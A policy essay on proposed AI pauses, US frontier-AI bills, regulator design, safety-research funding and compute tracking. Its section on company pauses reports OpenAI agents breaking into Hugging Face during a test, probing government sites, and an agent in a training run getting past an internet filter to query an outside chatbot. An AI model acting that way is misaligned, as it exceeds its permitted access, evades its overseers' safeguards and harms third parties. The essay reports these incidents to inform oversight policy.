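S. 4214 reverses this incentive. Companies can keep building now if Congress fails to pass an AI law, but under the moratorium the same failure would keep construction stopped. The industry would then need legislation, and opponents of AI would have a reason to block it. Blocking a bill in Congress is usually easier than passing one. The moratorium could last for years even if most members thought it should end, because they would have to agree on what to put in its place. A later Congress could repeal it without meeting any of the conditions, since no Congress can bind its successors.

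The elections of November 2026 give some idea of how legislation can stall. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won a House majority of at least 259 to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Yet some incoming committee leaders soon lobbied against a select panel on AI because it might take over part of their work. The Senate majority also falls short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto, which President Trump would be likely to use. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, and the process he created in June for developers to share models with the government is voluntary, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes.

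The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give the executive branch most of the control over when the pause ends. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by filling the department quickly and approving minimal rules, while one who liked it could prolong it by leaving posts empty. Requiring the department to be "fully staffed" is a poor test because large departments nearly always have vacancies. A literal reading might keep the pause going forever, and a loose one would let the secretary end it at will.

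Developers would have good reasons to help the department finish the rules, and could lend it experts, share test results and comment promptly on drafts. They would also have a reason to prefer whichever rules could be ready soonest, and officials under pressure to end an expensive pause might agree. The sponsors' condition that the rules be "clear" would not ensure that they were strict.

Better drafting could fix some of this. Congress could name the posts that must be filled, list the rules that must be in force, set deadlines for both, and make one official certify the result. Congress would also have to decide whether the pause resumes if a court strikes the rules down. It could guard against an endless pause by setting a date when the pause lapses unless Congress votes to renew it. But as that date approached, people who wanted to resume training would again have a reason to wait.

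### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 without any such law. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The two-week pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release, Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

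A wider pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The pause went beyond FLI's request in one respect, because it covered inference, which means running a finished model, but it applied to only one company. OpenAI set no end date. It said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

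Anthropic's pause was narrower. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (the settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

The companies decided what to stop and when to start again. No public authority appears to have ordered or verified any of these pauses. The pauses weaken the claim, which IBM's Christina Montgomery made to the Senate in 2023, that a pause might not be practical, because a leading developer stopped some of its most valuable work for weeks. They are much weaker evidence that a company would stay paused for a year while its competitors continued.

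Past promises are not reassuring on that point. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and claims that none of them took "meaningful steps" to honour these commitments. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had ended a pause only days before. But in February 2026 Anthropic had weakened its commitment so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026), even though a company's pause would matter most in a close race.

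### Checking a pause before the inspectors exist

The circularity objection is that a pause needs the oversight it is meant to create. FLI's proposal had this problem, and so does the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because its pause would begin before the department had a secretary, staff or office. Anyone caught training a covered model could go to prison, but few people would be responsible for detecting violations.

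The usual reply is that very few companies and sites are involved. A training run above 10²⁵ operations takes specialised hardware on a large scale, so officials from an existing department could start with a short list of companies and visit them all. S. 4214, for example, gives the Secretary of Energy power to issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and refuse future permits to owners who do not comply. Employees could also help, since a secret training run would need many people to keep quiet, and some of them would be risking their careers. Several current staff at AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

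This reply is convincing for construction, which is hard to hide, but less so for training. At the rate Lee calculated, the largest data centre of 2025 could in principle perform 10²⁵ operations in about 18 hours, then lawfully run existing chatbots for the rest of the month. An inspector's visit would show that the owner was able to break the pause, but not whether it had. Governments would have to develop technical monitoring to distinguish training from running existing models.

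Officials also cannot rely solely on what companies tell them. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An honest company could therefore unknowingly sign a false statement about its systems.

A short pause could reasonably begin with sworn declarations, company records and visits by existing officials. The longer the pause lasted, the more a developer could gain by cheating, so relying on these checks alone would make less sense.

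### What builds up while training stops

Nora Belrose's 2023 warning that capability could jump after a pause is known as the overhang objection. An overhang is the capacity to train larger models that accumulates while nobody is allowed to use it. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run grows fivefold every year, even during a pause. When a two-year pause ends, developers can go directly to a run 25 times (5 × 5) larger than any they have done. A six-month pause on the same assumption would allow a jump of only about 2.2 times.

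Without a pause, developers would also have reached 25 times the compute after two years, but they would have trained smaller models along the way. Researchers could have studied those models and found problems before the next increase. The pause would remove those intermediate steps.

The calculation assumes that companies would keep buying chips at the same rate while barred from using them to train frontier models. They would probably buy fewer, although existing products would still need many. If growth slowed to doubling each year, the jump after two years would be fourfold. Better training methods would increase either figure, since other research could continue during a pause.

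S. 4214 would stop the construction of data centres in the United States but allow training to continue. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would still let companies build data centres. Enacting both would limit construction and training, at a much higher economic cost.

A regulator could also prevent the jump after the pause. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the department could reject a plan for a training run 25 times larger than the last one and require the developer to increase compute by a factor of five, test the result and apply again. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders similarly suggested limiting the yearly growth of frontier capability. Such limits would keep progress slow for some time after the pause officially ended. The overhang is a serious objection to a pause that expires with no rules in place, as FLI's might have, but less so if a working regulator exists by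 the time the pause ends.

### Countries that do not join

Opponents of strict rules often argue that China would continue if the United States stopped. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to operate under voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. His reply is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address what a foreign competitor would do.

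Some heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development on similar terms. These promises commit them to little until somebody can show that the others have stopped, so the verification problem arises again abroad, where US officials have no right to inspect anything.

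Both of Sanders's bills would have the United States act first. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors also mention export controls. S. 4214 goes further by requiring the Commerce Department, from the day the bill became law, to prohibit exports of chips and computers for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium, which the United States itself would not yet have. Because the conditions include union jobs and local consent, hardly any country would qualify, so the rule would initially ban nearly all exports of AI hardware, even to allies. This would slow countries that depend on American chips, but it would also give them a strong reason to make their own or buy from someone else.

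Sanders compared the task to nuclear arms control, saying that Ronald Reagan had been "smart enough" to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports talking to China but not stopping first, because Reagan did not give up American missiles before the Soviet Union agreed to give up its own. Representative Ro Khanna asked for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping that week produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These measures fall far short of limits on training.

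The risk of a US pause depends on its length and on how far ahead American companies are. Trump told the United Nations that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If he is right, a pause of a few months would use up only part of the lead, which weakens the case against one. A pause with no end date is harder to defend on this ground, because nobody can say in advance how much of the lead would be left. Congress could limit the risk by letting the pause lapse if a foreign developer trained a model above the threshold, or by delaying its start until named countries had passed similar laws. To apply either clause, US officials would have to find out what was happening in data centres they could not enter.

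## The national authority: powers, staff and money

If a pause is to end when a regulator is ready, someone has to decide what the regulator needs. FLI borrowed its answer from the economist Anton Korinek, who proposed an "AI Control Council" for the United States in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence* (December 2021). ChatGPT did not exist yet, and Korinek's main example was the system that chose posts for Facebook and Instagram feeds, which was very good at keeping people engaged. According to the whistleblower Frances Haugen, Facebook knew from its own research that Instagram use was associated with body-image problems among teenage girls but did too little about it.

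Korinek distinguished the problem of direct control, where a company fails to make its AI system do what the company wants, from the problem of social control, where the system does what the company wants but harms other people. Companies have some commercial reason to work on direct control, but competition for profit makes social control harder, so he wanted a public body to take it on.

### Korinek's four powers

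The council would be able to:

1. Monitor AI development and decide which systems to oversee, using criteria such as the size of a model, the compute behind it or the number of people it reaches.
2. Require impact assessments, specify what companies must report, and run its own audits and experiments.
3. Curtail the risks and abuses that the assessments reveal, and enforce the remedies.
4. Publish the lessons, so that consumers, workers, investors and other developers know what to look out for.

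The Future of Life Institute (FLI) copied all four into its 2023 brief and added a duty to record safety incidents, such as a facial recognition error that leads police to arrest an innocent person. Korinek also wanted the council to fund research on direct control, but FLI made research funding a separate recommendation.

These powers work best on a product that people already use. Officials can measure a news feed's effects on its users, but a training run has no users, so they have to judge it from forecasts and from what they can see inside the company. The blueprint does not say how officials would get access to a company's premises, whether they could halt a run while they investigated, or where the council's money would come from. A regulator of frontier training needs answers to all three questions, as well as its own computers and secure storage for other people's confidential information.

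### Five bodies, real and proposed

The European Commission's AI Office is the closest yet to a working regulator of frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and it can request access to the source code for the evaluation. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

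Britain and the United States have technical institutes without these powers. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Both began in 2023 as "AI Safety Institutes", and both test models with the developers' agreement. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed turning the US institute into an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department that could enforce safety standards on models above certain thresholds.

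The FRONTIER Act would instead give legal powers to the Commerce Department. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring dated the introduction to June, when Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The printed bill is dated 22 July and its number is blank, which is consistent with introduction the next day.

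Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would go much further. A new National AI Charter Authority would license AI companies valued below $1 billion, and Congress would have to approve larger ones. Every charter would need renewal after ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal was still a framework on 28 November and had not been introduced as a bill.

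| Body | Legal power | Staff | Budget | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, fine developers | More than 140 planned in May 2024 | Part of the Commission's budget | Yes, on the EU market |
| UK AI Security Institute | None over developers | Civil servants, including technical researchers | £100 million announced in April 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute | No |
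| US CAISI | None over developers | Part of NIST | Up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024 | No |
| Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Make rules, receive reports, register large developers, license their assessors | A new Under Secretary; no number set | Fees for the register only | Yes, by emergency order |
| National AI Charter Authority (proposed) | License smaller companies, oversee compliance, manage federal tests | Not specified | Charter fees | Yes, by refusing release or ordering a shutdown |

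The figures for the three existing bodies show their early resources, not their current ones. The two American proposals would create strong powers, but neither specifies how many staff would exercise them.

In the meantime, the United States relies on an accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

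### Deciding whom the law covers

A regulator can only act against somebody the law covers, and small choices in the wording can leave out the developers who matter most. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". Two higher tiers depend on money, counted over three years together with affiliated companies:

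- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

A company leaves the lowest tier only if it meets both conditions, so one that had raised and spent $10 billion but sold nothing would stay there. It would not have to register, publish a safety framework or pay for an annual audit, however capable its unreleased model was. The spending test alone would better identify companies that can build something dangerous.

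The Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the rules to smaller training runs if better methods made them dangerous. The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can amend its threshold as the technology changes.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, shows how a bill's definitions can miss the systems and incidents it should cover. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The Department of Homeland Security would be able to order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the incident would have to happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties. The Hugging Face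 breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would also cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If the operator offers a system to others, that system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year, which a new model could not have done.

Jayapal's framework does not yet define "AI company". Without a definition, a bank, hospital or games studio that trains models could not know whether it needed a charter.

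### Getting information and keeping it safe

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would get most of their information from reports. A frontier developer would have 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control over the model. Every three months, large developers would also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This requirement is valuable because a company can use a powerful model for months before selling it, and a regulator that monitored only products would miss the risks from that use.

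The very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside assessor and give it access to their records, staff and systems. Officials would therefore depend heavily on what assessors and companies told them. The AI Act gives the Commission more direct technical access, but its powers over general-purpose models also rely on documents and access to the model rather than a right to enter data centres. That right matters most when a company denies that it is training anything. Sanders's data centre bill, S. 4214, provides for site inspections.

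Some of the information a regulator needs would be dangerous if it leaked. A report that explains how a model evaded its developer's controls could help somebody else repeat it, and a thief could use stolen parameters to run the model without any safeguards. The bill would limit incident reports to officials with a specific need to know and exempt the assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests. During a compliance audit, a developer could make the auditors work on its premises and restrict note-taking. A regulator can often test a model on the company's equipment instead of holding a copy, but its officials then have to trust that equipment.

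The bill is less clear about what officials may see. One provision gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the annual audit, while another requires a developer to send the unredacted version of anything it publishes with redactions. Companies would prefer that officials see only the redacted copy. Congress should settle this before a company and the regulator have to argue about it during an emergency.

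### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict work on a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

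That definition of "imminent" may be broader than its sponsors intended. It requires a present risk but does not clearly require the disaster to be close. Read literally, it would cover a model that could foreseeably help with a biological weapon next year, because that risk exists today. But a court might decide that Congress meant something more urgent.

An order would go through these steps:

1. Somebody alerts the Secretary, or the Secretary acts alone. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a licensed assessor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours.
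2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time. No technical assessment is necessary at this stage.
3. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The department has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
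4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. If the developer asked for a hearing, it lapses seven days after the decision when that comes sooner.
5. To continue, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. This takes a written finding with facts and reasons and, if the department has published relevant test methods, a technical assessment that applies them.
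6. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The government's timetable is tight. If a developer waited until day 10 to ask for a hearing and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only five days would remain to issue a final order. Without renewal, an order could last at most 135 days.

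The Secretary may suspend a frontier model's development, sale or internal use by the company, in whole or in part, so an order could ban one dangerous use and allow the rest. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, which would stop a developer from escaping it by slightly changing the model. But the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company partway through its first run of that size could argue that no frontier model existed yet, even though starting the run had made it a frontier developer.

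Courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional claims. A provisional order that lapsed might never face ordinary review, although the Secretary could not issue a similar one without materially different facts. Only the federal district court in Washington, DC could hear a challenge to a final order. It would have to set a schedule within ten days, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could set the order aside if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful, a standard that gives officials wide discretion on technical questions. The developer could then appeal to the DC Circuit.

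This is a reasonable compromise for an emergency. A developer could lose 45 days of work on thin evidence, but an ordinary lawsuit might not finish before the disaster happened. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

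None of this amounts to a general pause, because the Secretary would need a finding for each developer's work and could not stop everyone merely because standards were unfinished. The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress also passed Lieu's bill, it would have to say how Homeland Security's shutdown orders fit with that rule. Otherwise, developers could easily argue that they were free to ignore the orders.

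Trahan has since proposed a power that officials could use between receiving a report and declaring an emergency. Her revisions of 19 November would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The full text had not yet been released. Officials would probably use this power more often than the emergency one, since they are likely to hesitate before shutting down a company's main product.

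### Staff, computers and independence

Korinek thought the shortage of AI talent was severe and hoped experts would join his council because the stakes were so high. The stakes may attract some people, but AI companies can offer them far more money and access to the newest models. The work is also getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that "it's harder to conduct oversight" as models become more powerful.

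Congress could relax the usual hiring rules. The June discussion draft would give CAISI special authority to hire technical experts and authorise $100 million a year for the institute from 2027 to 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. That would be ten times its funding ceiling for 2024. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The sponsors later split the draft into smaller bills. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

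A regulator also needs enough compute to test a model without using the developer's machines. Korinek pointed out that private companies own the most powerful computers and the most advanced systems. A regulator with its own secure cluster can repeat a company's tests, run different ones and keep the results private until it has checked them. Jayapal's framework would include isolated government facilities for this, which would be expensive to keep up to date as models grew.

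Fees are one way to fund the authority without asking Congress for money every year. Jayapal would fund her authority from charter fees, just as charges on banks fund the main federal regulator of national banks. The FRONTIER Act also has fees, but they would cover only the cost of the register. Its emergency powers, rules and licensing of assessors would depend on annual appropriations, so a Congress that disliked the regulator could cut its funding without repealing the Act.

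Fee funding has a weakness for an AI regulator, because so few companies train frontier models. Many banks share the cost of bank supervision, so the budget doesn't depend on any one of them. An AI regulator might rely on five or six payers, and would lose a significant part of its income if one of them merged with another or moved its work abroad. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the fees by formula and providing a reserve.

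The regulator also needs some distance from politicians. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. The Secretary would have to consult this official before making an emergency finding, but could ignore the advice, so one political appointee would decide whether to shut down a leading American company. Fixed terms for the leaders of the expert staff, or a duty to publish their advice, would make it harder to suppress a warning.

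### A new agency or the existing ones

Korinek wanted a new council to work alongside existing regulators because they left gaps and mostly acted after harm had occurred. If a self-driving car crashed, the road safety regulator would lead and the council would only advise. The council would take charge of effects that no agency covered or that cut across several. In his example, a social network shows stockbrokers gloomy posts to move the market, and the council investigates together with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

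This division still works well for uses of AI, and it addresses much of the British and IBM case against a single regulator. It also makes the new body responsible for frontier training, which belongs to no one industry.

The alternative is to strengthen existing agencies. In April 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that there was "no AI exception to the laws on the books". Alex Engler of Brookings suggested letting certain agencies write rules for algorithms and issue subpoenas to examine them. Specialists in lending or medicine would keep regulating their own fields, and nobody would have to wait for a new agency to be set up. But Khan and Engler were addressing harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. An agency expert in credit scoring would have no particular skill at judging whether a partly trained model might help with a cyberattack.

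A middle course is to create a new office inside an existing department. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* notes that the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have required developers to file impact assessments with a new Bureau of Technology inside the FTC. The FRONTIER Act does something similar with its Under Secretary. Such an office can use its parent agency's lawyers, buildings and secure computers, but it also inherits the agency's priorities. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, and its leaders may not welcome an official who wants to suspend the country's most valuable models.

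Korinek's historical examples support the middle course better than he suggested. He wrote that the United States set up the Federal Aviation Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at the onset of the aviation and nuclear ages, but the Commerce Department regulated aviation safety from 1926, decades before the FAA existed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, after Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. These cases suggest that regulation can start in an office of an existing department, without waiting for a perfect agency, and that Congress should be ready to separate the office once the conflict of interest becomes serious.

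Sanders and Casar instead want a separate, Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. This would avoid Commerce's conflict of interest, but the department's secretary would still answer to the president.

### Licensing and the large firms

Large companies that ask for a licence requirement may benefit from it. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* records that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed Sam Altman's request for a licensing agency within days of the May 2023 hearing. The lawyers, tests and paperwork for a licence cost roughly the same whether the applicant has a thousand customers or a billion, so a large firm can spread the cost while a small rival may give up. The large firm will also know the regulator's staff better, and can argue for rules that its own products already meet.

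The usual reply is that thresholds exempt small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", not start-ups, in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is true of the expensive duties, since a company that has spent less than $1 billion on AI development in three years would not need an annual audit or an entry in the register. The FRONTIER Act is also milder than the 2023 licensing plans. A large developer would have to file its details and pay a fee before continuing to build frontier models, but officials would have no general power to refuse.

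Some small firms could still fall inside the lowest tier. The bill measures a model's compute by adding any later fine-tuning to the original training run. A start-up that adapted an open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for use by accountants might count as a frontier developer, even if the fine-tuning took only a weekend on one computer. It would then have to publish a safety report and report serious incidents, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Congress could avoid this by exempting modifications that use little compute and do not remove safeguards.

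A company trying to catch up with the leaders is a harder case, because it has to cross the threshold to compete and will face the full cost of compliance before it has the leaders' income. Exempting it would also mean exempting a dangerous model. The regulator could instead charge fees in proportion to revenue, publish free test tools and set deadlines for its own decisions so that a challenger does not wait a year for an answer. Incumbents would still have some advantage, and whether that is worth accepting depends on how dangerous one thinks the models are.

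Jayapal's framework has no exemption for small companies, so Franklin's reply does not apply to it. But it would do little to protect the largest companies. A chartered company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, not both, and could not take part in search, social media, retail, banking or pharmaceuticals. Google and Amazon would have to break up to comply. Khan, who had relied on existing law in 2023, endorsed the framework, comparing AI companies to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which have to meet public terms before doing business. Whether a licence protects or weakens incumbents therefore depends on its conditions.

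Requiring Congress to approve every company worth $1 billion or more would be a mistake. Members would be voting on individual companies, many of them in their own districts, and those with the best lobbyists would be most likely to win approval. A regulator that applies published criteria takes longer to set up, but its decisions are easier to check against those criteria.

### Public money for safety research

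A regulator can enforce standards only if someone knows how to write them, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brief argued that private companies invest too little in the research this requires. Korinek had blamed weak incentives, since the benefits go to the public at large. FLI contrasted nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers worldwide working specifically on making AI safe and aligned with human intentions. FLI thought the estimate was probably a lower bound.

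FLI wanted governments to fund three kinds of work:

- Alignment, which means getting AI systems to learn and behave as people intend.
- Robustness and assurance, so that critical systems work in unexpected conditions and operators can check that they do.
- Explainability and interpretability, which help people understand why a model produced a particular answer.

Experts in Britain and the United States were calling for national AI laboratories that would give researchers shared access to computers, data and training. FLI also proposed that, if governments built them, at least 25% of their resources should go to technical safety projects. Academic researchers would benefit a good deal, since many questions about large models cannot be studied on a university's own machines.

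The United States already has a version of such a laboratory. The National Science Foundation runs the National AI Research Resource, which provides researchers with data, training and computing. The June 2026 discussion draft would put the resource into permanent law, according to FedScoop. Congress could apply FLI's quota to it with one sentence of legislation.

Defining what counts as safety research would take longer. Making a chatbot more reliable is robustness research, but it also improves the product, so a company would probably have paid for it anyway. Applicants would quickly learn to describe ordinary work as safety work. The quota would do more good if reviewers reserved it for problems that companies neglect, and if the researchers could study recent models. A quarter of a public laboratory's time is less useful when it can only use models several years behind the ones a regulator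 has to judge.

Governments have begun to spend modest sums on research of this kind. In 2024 Canada announced C$50 million for an AI safety institute, which covers the institution as well as its research. In July 2025 the UK institute launched an international fund for alignment research worth £15 million, some of it from companies and charities. These sums cover different periods and purposes, so they cannot be added into a yearly total. CAISI's proposed $100 million a year would be larger than either, but it would also have to pay for testing and standards, and the draft's authorisation would run out after 2029.

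## Tracking computing power and large training runs

A regulator can't suspend a training run that it doesn't know about. The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to monitor computing at data centres, and wanted the firmware on AI chips, the built-in software that controls them, to alert regulators to large unauthorised runs. Chips like that are probably years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and found no working prototype of a chip that meters its own computation for a regulator. Until one exists, officials would have to track large runs by combining information from chip sales, data centres, cloud companies and developers.

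### Chip sales and data centres

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. With so few suppliers, governments could record each AI chip at the factory and each later sale. Even without such a register, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for several secret frontier training runs if somebody could bring the chips together.

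Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch AI has identified the sites that house about 15% of them, although it looked only for large data centres.

Export licences give the United States some sales records, but with large gaps. A company that buys chips for a data centre in Texas doesn't need a licence. A licence also doesn't show whether the chips were delivered. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. Buyers can also pass chips on to others. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling, and in November the department put it on a list of companies that face export restrictions. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require exporters to build chip location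 checks into their products. On 1 December, lawmakers were still trying to add a version of it to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud providers will have to verify where its chips are.

Governments could also keep a register of data centres. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. It defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP/s (Data Center Dynamics, *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*). Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials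 could then compare the two figures, because a site that uses far more electricity than its declared chips need may have undeclared ones.

Officials would also have to look for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size needs large cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a supermarket or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt limit rests on one open study, so intelligence agencies may do better. But it assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

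### What cloud companies know about their customers

A developer can also rent chips from a cloud provider. Cloud providers already record the type of chip each customer uses, for how many hours and with what network connections, because they need it for billing. Know-your-customer checks add the customer's identity and purpose. The 2023 order applied identity checks to foreign customers of American cloud companies.

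The Commerce Department went further on 16 November 2026. Its new export rule covers advanced chips supplied to data centres anywhere in the world. Suppliers need a licence if the data centre will give a company based in China, or in another restricted country, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles, and the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At typical efficiency, that many chips would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule should flag a customer long before it could train a frontier model.

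The supplier has to ask who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers training or supplying models on behalf of a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so the company can't avoid the rule by using an intermediary.

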